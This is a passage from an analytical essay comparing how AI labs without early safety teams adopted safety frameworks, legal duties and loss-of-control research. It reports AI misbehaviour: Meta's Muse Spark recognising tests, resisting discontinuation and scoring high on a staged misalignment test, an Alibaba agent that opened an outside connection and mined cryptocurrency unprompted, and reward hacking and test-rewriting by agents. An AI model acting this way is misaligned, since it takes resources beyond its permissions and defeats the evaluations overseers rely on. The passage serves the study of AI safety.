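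A reasonable case for Meta's rule is that withholding a model protects nobody and deprives people of its benefits if an equally dangerous one is free to download. But every developer can make this argument, and many small increases in danger can then add up to a large one without any single model reaching the threshold. Meta was also a main supplier of the free models that made up the baseline.

The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, criticised the ambiguity of "uniquely" when Meta's framework came out. It also pointed out that Meta had considered only misuse by people, not what AI agents might do on their own. METR's comparison supports the second criticism, since eight of the twelve frameworks dealt with loss of control, autonomy or automated AI research, and Meta's did not. Meta added loss of control in its April 2026 version.

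The group's third objection was that Meta's framework requires a model to have every enabling capability before it crosses a threshold, so a model that greatly helps with a single important step might not cross it. This fairly describes Meta's first round of tests. It is less clearly true of the whole framework, because a model can reach "high" by significantly improving performance on key tasks. Meta gives no numbers for "significant" and leaves the judgement to senior managers, saying the science of evaluation isn't yet good enough for fixed figures.

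Meta can also revise the framework after a model has crossed a threshold. If a model seems to enable a scenario, Meta pauses development and looks for other obstacles between the scenario and the catastrophe. If it finds any, it adds them to the framework as new scenarios and reclassifies the model, possibly at a lower level. This may be sensible when the original scenario was badly chosen, but it also lets a company under commercial pressure move a threshold when it would otherwise restrict the company's model.

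Despite these weaknesses, Meta accepted in the framework that some models may be too dangerous to release. It also specified when it would stop developing a model, which it had promised only in general terms at Seoul. The Center for AI Policy welcomed these steps but noted that Meta had not published the framework entirely by choice, since it had signed the Seoul commitments. The framework's date fits that account, and so does its text. Meta cites the commitments in the first sentence on scope, then sets thresholds that suit a business planning to keep publishing model weights.

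xAI relied more on numbers. In the full version of August 2025, it defined a catastrophe as more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or attacks on critical infrastructure. It developed a set of harmless and restricted questions about biology and chemistry with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and set a limit on how many of the restricted ones its models could answer. Such a limit is easy to check. But it measures how well the safeguards work, and as the Future of Life Institute observed, xAI didn't connect it to any particular threat scenario.

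### Mistral and Zhipu after the deadline

Mistral and Zhipu made the same promise as Meta and xAI and had not kept it by mid-2026. The record on Zhipu is slightly inconsistent. In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute listed its framework as published, with implementation in progress. At about the same time METR listed Zhipu among the companies without one, as did the Institute's own 2026 index. The Institute's 2025 entry may have come from Zhipu itself, since the Future of Life Institute (2025) had asked signatories to choose the description that best fitted their progress.

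It has become harder for a company to justify having no safety framework by saying its models are too weak for one to matter. Zhipu released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), judged that it was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. CAISI finished its assessment on 8 July, about three weeks after the weights became available to download. Outside testing can partly make up for what a developer doesn't publish, but it can't delay a release if it happens afterward.

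Mistral objected to the Future of Life Institute's index, which ranked it last. According to *Mistral dernier d'un classement sur la gestion des risques IA*, an AFP story published by Boursorama, the company argued that the criteria were designed for closed models. With open weights, it said, businesses decide how to set up a model and can build the controls they need. Mensch took the same position in 2023. The argument has some force when the risk is that a model gives a bank's customer an offensive answer, but not when the person who downloads the model wants to do harm. Open weights also don't prevent a developer from publishing a framework, as Meta had shown.

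Mistral now tests for dangerous capabilities in some form. On 6 October 2026 it opened a preview of Mistral Large 4, its biggest model. It announced that cybersecurity companies, selected partners and state authorities would test a version with less moderation and stronger cyber capabilities before it released the weights. This resembles the elicitation that METR looks for in a framework. Mistral also advertised its result on a test of reproducing a real software flaw and then fixing it, reporting a score of 82 per cent, the highest of any model. Leading closed models scored close to zero because they refused the task.

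Mistral published the weights on 29 October. CNA's *Mistral AI publicly releases Large 4, targets cybersecurity users* quotes Pierre Stock, the company's vice-president of science, as saying "It's impossible to contain access" once a model is out. He meant this partly as a benefit, since nobody can cut users off. By Mistral's figures, the model refused an average of 96.6 per cent of harmful requests in three public tests, according to the Russian-language news report *Mistral открыла веса ИИ-модели с триллионом параметров* (2026). But Mistral warned that the download doesn't include the safeguards on its own service.

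A framework would have required Mistral to state beforehand what test result would lead it to withhold the weights, and Mistral isn't known to have done so. The tests with state authorities may have been thorough, and the benefits for defenders may well outweigh the risks, but outsiders have no threshold for judging the decision. Neither Mistral nor Zhipu is known to have published a framework since the Institute's index came out.

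### China's pledge

Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign in Seoul in May 2024, although the organisers had approached others. Seven months later, 17 Chinese companies made the AI safety pledge mentioned earlier. CAICT, the institute that tests Chinese models, announced the pledge, and an industry alliance guided by the same ministry led the work.

Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, compares the Chinese commitments with the Seoul ones. In both, companies promise to red-team their models for severe threats, disclose what the models can and can't do, and set up internal bodies responsible for safety. Because some of the wording is identical, Singer concludes that the Seoul commitments directly inspired the Chinese ones. Two groups working independently are very unlikely to write the same wording seven months apart, so this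 is among the clearest cases of spillover in the comparison.

The Chinese pledge leaves out the central part of the Seoul text. It has no red lines, meaning levels of risk that a company promises not to cross, and no steps to follow if a model reaches one. Singer suggests that the government wanted to appear supportive of AI after its earlier crackdown on technology companies hurt the economy. The pledge also has provisions that the Seoul text lacks, including more detailed requirements for data and infrastructure security and a line on safety measures for open-source projects.

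Pledges of this kind can become rules in China. According to Singer, recommendations by the same industry alliance in 2019 and 2020 formed the basis of later regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. Chinese companies therefore have more reason to take an industry pledge seriously than its voluntary status suggests.

The organisers reissued the pledge in July 2025, with slightly more emphasis on frontier risks and international cooperation. This version has companies define "realistic safety risk baselines", which could become thresholds but don't commit anyone to stopping. In *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, Elmgren, Singer and Guest (2025) report that DeepSeek was missing from this second round and that none of the Chinese companies that had signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them.

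A reader disputed this in a comment under the article, arguing that the second document was only a plan for future work, so DeepSeek's missing signature meant nothing. The reader added that DeepSeek and other companies had already disclosed in July 2025 how they were carrying out the first pledge. If the reader is right, Elmgren and colleagues read too much into DeepSeek's absence. But a disclosure of existing measures isn't a safety framework, and a year later the Future of Life Institute found no such framework from DeepSeek, Alibaba or Zhipu.

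China's most detailed framework for severe risks came from outside the big model companies. In July 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing company that works on AI safety, published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework. They also tested Chinese and foreign models against it. Elmgren and colleagues describe this as a major step, because Chinese evaluators had previously done little work on subjects such as strategic deception or help with biological and nuclear weapons. The Shanghai researchers used Inspect, testing software from Britain's AI Security Institute. In February 2026 they published an updated risk analysis, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026).

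The Shanghai framework shows that Chinese researchers know these methods and can apply them to Chinese models, but it doesn't commit Alibaba, DeepSeek or Zhipu to anything. Government interest is growing too. In September 2025 China's most influential AI standards body published a second version of its AI Safety Governance Framework. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) finds that this version shows increasing concern about loss of control and the misuse of open-source models. Chinese companies are therefore more likely to lack frameworks because they wait for the state to set requirements than because they are unfamiliar with the idea. So far the state has required tests of content.

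### Laws in Europe and the United States

By the time Meta and xAI had published their first safety frameworks, lawmakers were making such frameworks a legal requirement. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), who studied the twelve frameworks for the non-profit SaferAI, note that new laws increasingly use the frameworks to hold companies accountable.

| Measure | Start | Labs it reaches |
|---|---|---|
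| EU AI Act, duties for models with systemic risk | 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 | Any lab that offers such a model in the EU |
| EU Code of Practice, safety chapter (voluntary) | July 2025 | Signed by OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Mistral and xAI |
| California's SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and almost certainly xAI |
| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Probably the same five |
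| Illinois's SB 315 | Unconfirmed | Large frontier developers |

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. They can show that they do so by following the Code of Practice, whose first safety commitment is to adopt a state-of-the-art framework. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that they may also comply by other means. The encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Mistral among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta declined to sign, but the Act still applies to it. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu aren't known to have signed, and the Act would also apply to them if they offered a sufficiently powerful model in Europe.

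The Code helps explain how Mistral can claim to comply with European law without publishing a framework. Signatories such as Mistral must give their framework to the EU's AI Office, but they need to publish a summary only if doing so helps to assess or reduce systemic risk. Mistral may therefore have a framework that the public hasn't seen.

It is also uncertain whether Large 4 counts as a model with systemic risk. The Act presumes so above 10²⁵ computing operations in training. A common estimate is six operations for each active parameter and each token, or word fragment, of training text. Large 4 has 49 billion active parameters, so it would cross the line at about 34 trillion tokens:

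10²⁵ / (6 × 49 × 10⁹) ≈ 3.4 × 10¹³

Other developers have trained on similar amounts of text, and Mistral hasn't disclosed its own figure.

California's SB 53 is stricter about publication. It requires a large frontier developer to write a framework, publish it on its website and comply with it. The law applies in full to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. By the same estimate, Large 4 would have to be trained on about 340 trillion tokens to reach that level, so Mistral is very probably exempt. DeepSeek and Zhipu probably are too. Alibaba exceeds the revenue threshold, but it isn't clear that it has trained a model with that much computing power.

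New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 contain similar duties. All three American measures define a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. OpenAI's own threshold is far higher, at thousands of deaths or grave injuries or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic, the first company to publish a framework, has written a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for the legal definition because of the law, and it keeps its older policy for more extreme risks.

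Meta and xAI published their first versions in February 2025, before the duties in any of these laws began, so the laws cannot explain that decision, though they may explain some of what followed. xAI had signed the chapter that asks for a framework, and it released its full version 18 days after the European duties took effect. Meta released its second version three months after SB 53 came into force. Having a framework was voluntary for these two companies for less than a year, and any framework they publish from 2026 onwards is weak evidence of what they would do without legal pressure. Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu are under no clear legal duty to publish a framework, and none of them has.

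## Loss-of-control risk and alignment research

Labs had ordinary business or political reasons to adopt the other practices. RLHF improved their products, testing for harmful content helped them avoid scandals, and governments set a deadline for safety frameworks. Until about 2025, labs had few such reasons to research loss of control. Earlier models could do little without a person directing them, so few customers wanted this research, and hardly any law mentioned it. It was also the early safety teams' own subject, and Orseau and Armstrong's 2016 paper on agents that resist interruption is one example. If an industry without those teams had lacked any of these practices, it would probably have been this one.

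Commercial incentives have since changed because developers now sell agents, which use tools to carry out long tasks with little supervision. A customer whose agent deletes the wrong files, or rewrites a test so that broken code passes, has a small alignment problem and may pay for a model that causes fewer. The comparison labs' conduct before agents became a business is therefore better evidence about the early teams' influence than the labs' later conduct.

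### What the labs' leaders said

Yann LeCun, who founded FAIR and was Meta's chief AI scientist until the end of 2025, argued for years that fear of losing control of AI was misplaced. In a 2019 essay for *Scientific American*, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador wrote that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. They argued that evolution gave humans that drive, whereas a machine would have only the goals its designers chose. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, objected in an online debate that a machine told to fetch coffee has a reason to stop anyone from switching it off, since it can't fetch coffee when it is off. LeCun replied that designers would build safeguards into the machine's objective and correct the objective if it caused trouble.

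He also thought the debate was premature. In 2023 he told the *Financial Times* that it made little sense until someone had a design for a system that could learn as well as a cat. A year later he told the *Wall Street Journal* that talk of AI as an existential threat was "complete B.S." He expected engineers to make advanced AI safe the way they had made jet engines safe, by improving real designs.

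LeCun thought that whether AI was safe depended on its design. He called language models hard to control, and in 2022 he proposed a different kind of system, which would plan its actions to satisfy objectives that included built-in guardrails. He didn't worry about language models mainly because he considered them a dead end. If they become capable enough to act on their own, his doubts about controlling them are an argument for the research that Meta wasn't doing.

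Arthur Mensch was dismissive for other reasons. He told the *New York Times* in 2024 that talk of artificial general intelligence was about creating God, and that as an atheist he didn't believe in it. He was more concerned about American companies' influence on other cultures. The same year, extending the comparison he had made in 2023, he told French senators that people who write this kind of software always control what comes out of it, and that nobody can be controlled by a programming language. But developers don't write a language model's behaviour line by line, as they would a program's. In Mistral's own tests, Large 4 didn't refuse every harmful request, which shows that the company's control over it was incomplete.

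Elon Musk disagreed with both of them about the danger. When he presented xAI in July 2023, he argued that an AI built to understand the universe would want humanity to survive because people make the world more interesting. This is a theory of alignment, but xAI isn't known to have published research testing it.

Leaders of the Chinese developers have said less. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, presented AI that improves itself and surpasses people as a long-term goal, a step that many safety researchers fear. Two months later Chen Deli, a senior researcher at DeepSeek, told a conference in Wuzhen that he was positive about the technology but pessimistic about its effect on society, Reuters reported. He was worried mainly about jobs, because AI could take over most human work within 10 to 20 years.

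Outsiders disagree about how to interpret official Chinese statements, partly because the Chinese term for AI safety also means AI security. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) cites Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark's claim that China cares about the same risks as Americans do, but urges caution about such claims. It calls the December 2024 pledge a perfect example of "imagined convergence". The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found more concrete talk of catastrophic risk and pointed to the February 2025 launch of the China AI Safety and Development Association, which describes itself as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes.

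Such talk seems to have had little effect on the companies. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, on the World AI Conference in Shanghai, found that leading Chinese labs generally treat safety as a compliance obligation rather than a research priority. Several attendees blamed American limits on computing power, which leave the labs less for testing. Those limits may explain why the labs run few large evaluations, but writing a policy on loss of control takes hardly any computing power.

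The Chinese state hasn't required such a policy either. China's revised Cybersecurity Law has a new clause on AI but no new legal requirements, according to Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China #23*. *AI Safety in China #24* reported that a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged loss-of-control risk but gave it medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term. Official interest may be growing, since the newsletter reported in September 2026 that the country's AI regulator had flagged loss of control.

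### Counts of safety papers

Published research is a better guide than interviews to what a lab worked on. In the largest comparison, *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), Strauss, Moure and colleagues examined papers from five companies and six American universities between January 2020 and March 2025. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI by searching the research database OpenAlex for titles and abstracts with terms such as "language model" or "transformer", and adding papers from OpenAI's and Anthropic's websites.

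The researchers then searched the papers for words such as "safety", "bias", "privacy" and "evaluation", which about half of them contained. They used an OpenAI model to check whether each of these was really about safety and reliability, which left 1,178 papers, 383 from companies and 795 from universities. They also used a model to sort each paper into one of eight categories based on its title and abstract.

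The table counts the five companies' papers on all kinds of generative AI. Strauss and colleagues divide credit for each paper among its authors, so a company with two of a paper's four authors is credited with half a paper.

| Company | Generative-AI papers | Share of the five companies' total | Citations per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, including DeepMind | 969 | 63% | 72 |
| Microsoft | 369 | 24% | 32 |
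| Meta | 64 | 4% | 196 |
| OpenAI | 64 | 4% | 278 |
| Anthropic | 62 | 4% | 131 |

These shares don't measure safety work, and Meta's is almost certainly too low. FAIR has been publishing since 2013, but Strauss and colleagues collected papers from OpenAI's and Anthropic's websites and not from Meta's. Google's total is too high for this comparison because it includes staff who never worked at DeepMind.

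The labs with early safety teams stand out more clearly in research on safety and reliability. Strauss and colleagues found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for this research than any of the leading universities, and that Google DeepMind also published more papers on it than any of those universities. They don't report the same of Meta or Microsoft. Across the five companies, about 16 per cent of papers concerned safety and reliability, compared with 12 per cent at the universities.

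But the definition is too broad to isolate loss of control. It includes privacy, bias and ordinary reliability, and even the alignment category covers work that makes a model more helpful to its users. In the peer-reviewed version, published in *IEEE Access*, Strauss and colleagues (2026) call the 1,178 papers "risk and reliability" research, which is a better description.

Strauss and colleagues also think the early teams' influence was partly harmful. They trace alignment research and model evaluation to a philosophy of existential risk that spread through the companies and later into universities. They argue that this philosophy, together with commercial incentives, drew attention away from harms that products already cause. Only 4 per cent of the companies' papers dealt with high-risk areas such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. If Strauss and colleagues are right,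 the early teams greatly influenced what the industry studies and displaced some other safety work.

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) gives a narrower count, limited to research that could help make AI systems unlikely to cause large-scale accidents or misuse. It covers only Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI, the labs with early safety teams, and mentions Meta and Microsoft as other companies that would be relevant by some criteria. The closest thing to a direct comparison is therefore still the Future of Life Institute's count for 2023, which included no papers from Meta.

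Chinese research on severe risks has grown, but the available totals aren't broken down by company. Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) counted nearly 15 technical papers a month on frontier AI safety over six months and attributed a substantial portion of them to 11 research groups. Concordia AI's review of 2024, *AI Safety in China*, recorded more than 40 Chinese safety evaluations and at least three government-backed institutes that published tests for frontier risks. The only figure for the comparison labs is the Future of Life Institute's count of four Alibaba papers. China evidently has researchers who study these risks, but few are known to work for Alibaba, DeepSeek or Z.ai.

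### Meta's rules for loss of control

Meta's first framework, from 2025, covered only cyberattacks, fraud and weapons. The second version, dated 7 April 2026, added loss of control, which OpenAI's report on GPT-4 had covered 37 months earlier.

Meta defines loss of control as people losing, with no feasible way to regain, the ability to direct, modify, contain or shut down AI systems that could significantly affect the world. Its framework focuses on testing models before release and monitoring them in use, two safeguards that would have to fail before many of the possible disasters could happen, and doesn't try to list the disasters themselves. Meta assumes that if either safeguard fails, catastrophic harm would eventually follow, because it would be unrealistic to expect the system always to behave as intended. LeCun had argued for years that designers could rely on correcting a system's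 objectives as they went along.

The decision procedure for a new model has seven steps:

1. Staff compare the planned model with similar ones and hold workshops with experts to look for new threats.
2. They test a version without safeguards on fairly simple tasks. They check whether it can complete software work that would take a professional two hours or more, perform differently on a benchmark when a test invites it to, or pursue a conflicting side task without doing its main task badly. If it can do none of these, its risk is "moderate or lower".
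3. If it can do any of them, they test whether it can do the work of a senior research engineer at Meta, recognise tests and adapt to them undetected, or get round a monitoring system.
4. If the model could substantially contribute to one of Meta's threat scenarios, staff examine the threat further and prepare safety cases, which are structured arguments about whether a system is safe enough. The Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk then rate the model's risk as high or critical.
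5. Staff add safeguards, try to defeat them, and estimate the risk that remains.
6. The Chief AI Officer or the director asks for more tests, requires more safeguards or approves the model. Deployment needs the Chief AI Officer's approval.
7. Meta publishes a preparedness report with the results and its reasons for releasing the model.

The executive in charge of Meta's AI makes the final decision, and the director who runs the assessment works under him. Meta's board and an internal compliance group also have oversight, but the framework gives neither a vote on individual models.

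The new version makes it easier for a model to reach the upper risk levels but relaxes what Meta must do when one does. A model no longer has to "uniquely enable" a threat scenario to count as high risk, and the prescribed response to a critical model has changed from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations". Meta may continue development only if it has shown that its safeguards reduce the risk to moderate. Read strictly, this still requires Meta to stop developing a model that nobody can make safe, but stopping is now the exception rather than the normal response.

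Meta also gives example limits for a model's tendencies. The model should score at least 40 per cent on MASK, a test of honesty under pressure, and should misbehave in no more than 50 per cent of the scenarios in Agentic Misalignment, a staged test in which a model can harm its employer to protect itself or its goals. Meta has not yet set a threshold for a model that copies itself to outside computers or acquires resources, a threat it says needs more research. OpenAI had asked outside researchers to test for roughly this danger in 2023.

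Meta has also promised a model specification, a public description of how its models should behave. It will cover honesty, accepting shutdown and not seeking power by coercion, and later preparedness reports will measure how well each model follows it. OpenAI had published a similar document, the Model Spec, in May 2024.

### The Muse Spark reports

On 8 April 2026, Meta announced these rules and launched Muse Spark, the first model under them. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April, rated the model's loss-of-control risk as moderate or lower. The model did poorly when it had to pursue a hidden aim alongside its main task, and it could not do research on its own well enough to speed up AI development dangerously.

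Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Muse Spark had the highest rate of evaluation awareness it had observed. Evaluation awareness means that a model recognises when it is being tested. If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, the results are a poor guide to how it will behave with customers. In a follow-up, Meta found evidence that awareness had affected the model's behaviour in three of 20 evaluations. None concerned dangerous capabilities or the decision to launch, and the effect appeared mainly in outside evaluations with publicly available materials.

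The follow-up is somewhat reassuring, because Muse Spark almost never mentioned that it might be in a test when Meta tested it for dangerous capabilities. But a model can recognise a test without mentioning it, and Meta concedes that it can't rule out a model sophisticated enough to make the whole evaluation look credible. Meta's public announcement, *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), was less careful, stating that the evaluations "confirm" that Muse Spark lacks the autonomy to pose such risks.

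Muse Spark also showed some tendency to preserve itself and resist being discontinued, though only in controlled tests. LeCun argued in 2019 that machines wouldn't have such drives unless designers put them there. Meta presumably didn't intend them, so the result counts against his argument. But the model may have been acting out a familiar story about a threatened AI, which would be weak evidence of a lasting drive.

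Muse Spark scored 47.7 per cent on Agentic Misalignment, just under Meta's example limit of 50. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 both scored zero. Meta announced the framework containing this limit on the day of the launch, so it very probably knew Muse Spark's score by then.

Three months later Meta released Muse Spark 1.1, which outside developers can use to build agents. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) again rated loss-of-control risk as moderate or lower, but Meta could no longer rule out high cybersecurity risk before safeguards were applied. The table compares the two versions on tests of honesty, behaviour and awareness.

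| Test | What a higher score means | Muse Spark | Muse Spark 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MASK | More honest under pressure | 89.1 | 95.7 |
| Agentic Misalignment | More harmful acts in staged scenarios | 47.7 | 1.1 |
| AgentDojo | More successful attacks through hidden instructions | 11.9 | 0.7 |
| Google DeepMind's situational-awareness tests | Better at working out its own circumstances | 29.3 | 55.1 |

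The fall from 47.7 to 1.1 could mean that Meta largely fixed the problem, or that the new model recognises a well-known public test. The second explanation is plausible because the previous model showed awareness of being tested and the new one scored higher in the last row. The improvement on AgentDojo is commercially useful, since businesses don't want agents that obey instructions hidden in web pages.

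Labs with early safety teams developed several of the tests in these reports. Anthropic created Agentic Misalignment, and Google DeepMind created the tests of stealth and situational awareness. Meta adopted tests from these labs as well as their research topic, so its evaluations are poor evidence that a company would have developed this work independently.

In September 2026 Mark Zuckerberg said Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). He also implied that the industry didn't need a general slowdown. The delay suggests safety concerns can now hold up a launch at Meta. But "safety and security" could refer to cyberattacks as easily as to loss of control, so the delay is weaker evidence about the latter.

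### Alignment work at the other comparison labs

No other comparison lab has published anything on loss of control as detailed as Meta's reports. xAI's framework of August 2025 covers the subject and uses the same honesty test as Meta, but its limit is lenient, requiring only that a model lie in fewer than half of the cases. xAI hasn't disclosed any research team working on the problem, and it may not have one, since the Future of Life Institute found no meaningful safety team there.

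Mistral has published no known research on loss of control. It signed the EU's Code of Practice, which lists loss of control as a systemic risk, so it may have to assess that risk for its most powerful models. It has not disclosed any such assessment.

The evidence that a lab did no forward-looking alignment research is somewhat better for Z.ai, which told the Future of Life Institute in 2026 that all of its Safety Center's work was immediate product safety. In September of that year, Concordia AI reported that Z.ai had released GLM-5.3 in stages. Staged release is a form of caution, but it doesn't require research on control.

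DeepSeek is harder to judge. The *South China Morning Post* reported in 2025, citing an unnamed source, that the company had tested its models for frontier risks, including whether they could copy themselves. DeepSeek hasn't published the results. In October 2026 Concordia AI also covered how the company reduces reward hacking, where an agent earns a high score without doing what its developers wanted. Amodei, Christiano and others described this problem in 2016 in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, but for a company that trains agents it is also a practical fault that wastes computing time and produces bad software.

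An incident at Alibaba is the best evidence that labs would have taken up loss-of-control risk even without the early safety teams. *Let It Flow* (December 2025), a paper by Alibaba researchers, describes training an agent that, without instructions to do so, opened a connection to an outside computer and used the company's processors to mine cryptocurrency. Alibaba's ordinary security systems flagged the activity, and the researchers then prepared training data to discourage such behaviour. They did not need a theory of loss of control to notice the problem, but they encountered it only once they had an agent capable of causing it, nearly a decade after the early teams had begun to study it.

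Chinese state testers may now push the companies further. *AI Safety in China #26* reports that CAICT added deception, self-awareness and loss of control to its safety benchmark in February 2026. In May, Concordia AI's monitoring showed that safeguards against misuse were improving while loss-of-control safety stagnated.

### What changed at Meta

Meta says it changed its approach because more capable models need more advanced safety work. This explanation fits biology, where Muse Spark probably reached the high-risk level before safeguards were applied. It is less convincing for loss of control, because Meta concluded that Muse Spark wasn't capable enough to pose that risk. Alibaba and Z.ai also have strong models, but neither has published comparable rules.

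California's SB 53 explains more of the change in Meta's framework. The law, in force since January 2026, includes a model evading its developer's or user's control in its definition of catastrophic risk. Meta's new framework follows the law closely. It uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations, provides for sending the authorities summaries of risks from models used inside the company, and gives employees a channel for reporting what the law calls a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety". Meta lists the threshold, the internal-use reports and the employee protections among its changes from the first version.

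But SB 53 lets developers choose their own tests and doesn't require a model specification. Meta could probably have complied with a short section on loss of control and a much shorter report on Muse Spark. The extra effort is easier to explain by changes in leadership and staff. Alexandr Wang became Chief AI Officer in mid-2025. That March, he had co-written *Superintelligence Strategy* with Dan Hendrycks, xAI's outside adviser. *Superintelligence Strategy* treated loss of control as a serious danger. LeCun left six months after Wang arrived. Meta also hired staff with a background in the field, including Nathaniel Li, the contact for the Muse Spark 1.1 report, who had been lead author of a widely used test of hazardous knowledge.

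LeCun's departure probably mattered less than these arrivals, because he hadn't run the teams that built Meta's products. His view may still have made alignment research an unattractive career at FAIR.

xAI allows a rough check on these explanations. It almost certainly falls under the same Californian law, it builds models of broadly similar strength, and its founder has worried about AI for longer than Wang has worked at Meta. Yet its known work on loss of control consists of little more than a section in its framework and an honesty test. Law and a worried leader therefore don't seem to be enough to produce much alignment research. Meta's larger budget is one possible reason for the difference, and its decision to employ people to do the work is another.

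## How practices passed from one lab to another

If the comparison labs relied on the early safety teams' work when they adopted their first safety practices, they aren't evidence of what the industry would have done without those teams. Their technical papers suggest that most of them did rely on it. Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek credit methods from OpenAI or Anthropic, and Mistral took much of its approach from Meta. Staff who changed labs also helped spread practices. Marie-Anne Lachaux and Thibaut Lavril, for instance, co-wrote both the Llama 2 and Mistral 7B papers. By 2026 Meta was also using safety tests that Anthropic and Google DeepMind had developed.

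### Tests for copying

Four kinds of evidence bear on whether a lab copied a practice: timing, shared wording, citations and testimony. Timing can rule out copying, because nobody can copy what doesn't exist yet, but it can't show that copying happened. Shared wording is stronger evidence when the words are unusual. Two companies could easily both forbid "harmful content", but they are unlikely to choose the same three categories in the same order independently. A citation shows that researchers knew about earlier work, though people also cite papers out of courtesy. Testimony is the most direct evidence, but people can misremember where they got an idea.

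Meta's preference training for Llama 2 passes all four tests. Anthropic had published *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) 15 months earlier. Anthropic's researchers collected separate comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, because the two often conflict, and released the data. *Llama 2* cites this conflict to explain why Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. Meta also used Anthropic's "context distillation" method and kept the name.

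Meta's researchers credit OpenAI's InstructGPT paper for the formula that turns reward scores into probabilities. They changed it by subtracting a margin from the difference between two answers' scores, and they made the margin larger when the raters had a stronger preference. If the preferred answer scores two points more and the margin is one, the formula gives it a probability of 73 per cent instead of 88, so training keeps pushing the scores apart.

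Meta used the other labs' data as well as their methods. It trained its first reward models on public comparisons while its own raters were still at work, and it kept those comparisons in the final mixture. Of the 2.9 million comparisons Meta lists, about 166,000 came from Anthropic and 190,000 from OpenAI, together 12 per cent. Meta trained its safety reward model on all 44,000 of Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons. This is stronger evidence of influence than a citation, which may be only a courtesy.

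Meta's copying doesn't establish how much it needed the other labs. It collected 1.4 million comparisons itself, so it could probably have done without Anthropic's data and lost only some time. It also had other sources for some of its methods. For choosing the best of several answers, the Llama 2 paper cites Anthropic and two earlier papers, one by Thomas Scialom, who was also a lead author on Llama 2. The early safety teams probably contributed most by providing evidence that the whole procedure worked.

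FAIR's adversarial testing of chatbots does not meet the tests for having been copied from labs with early safety teams, since it drew on computer security and predates DeepMind's first paper on red teaming by more than two years. When Anthropic released its own collection of attacks in 2022, it compared them with FAIR's smaller set, so if there was any copying, the labs with early safety teams copied FAIR.

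### What Alibaba, Mistral and DeepSeek took

Alibaba's researchers write in *Qwen Technical Report* (2023) that they followed the 2017 paper by OpenAI and DeepMind and the InstructGPT paper. They took the idea of training a reward model on a very large set of comparisons, then refining it on a higher-quality set, from Anthropic. They also adopted an OpenAI format that marks who is speaking in a conversation.

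Alibaba seems to have wanted these methods mainly to make a better assistant. Its researchers tested their reward model on Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons but report no test on its harmlessness comparisons. To compare whole models, they had people rank answers to 300 Chinese instructions by qualities such as helpfulness and informativeness. For safety, Alibaba annotated its own examples of violence, bias and pornography.

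Mistral borrowed mostly second-hand, taking part of its approach to safety from Meta, another comparison lab, which had itself learned from Anthropic and OpenAI. Jiang and colleagues based their optional safety prompt on Llama 2's. They also had Mistral 7B sort messages into three forbidden categories: illegal activities, hateful or violent content, and unqualified advice. Meta had given its testers almost the same three categories, in the same order, three months earlier, and both companies illustrate the last one with medical, legal and financial advice.

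Mistral's next model, described in *Mixtral of Experts* (2024), used direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method from Stanford. DPO also drew on the early teams' work, since the Stanford researchers had tested it on Anthropic's dialogues and on summaries that OpenAI's raters had compared.

DeepSeek's use of constitutional AI is the clearest case of a lab taking a safety method without its safety purpose. In this method, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model guided by written principles judges harmfulness in place of people, and also criticises and rewrites its own answers. DeepSeek's researchers credit the method in *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). They had DeepSeek-V3 vote on answers that no simple rule could check, and used the votes as feedback. They report better results in subjective evaluations of the model's answers, and don't mention harmlessness.

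Alibaba kept more of the original purpose of Anthropic's procedure. *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024) describes how Alibaba's researchers compiled principles on matters such as safety and values, then had models write some answers that followed the principles and others that broke them, as training data. Anthropic's procedure starts with answers a model gives without such instructions and improves them, so Alibaba adapted the idea.

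| Paper | Preference training | Safety tuning | Constitutional AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Llama 2* | OpenAI's formula with a margin; some data from OpenAI and Anthropic | Anthropic's harmlessness data and context distillation | Discussed, but people rated the answers |
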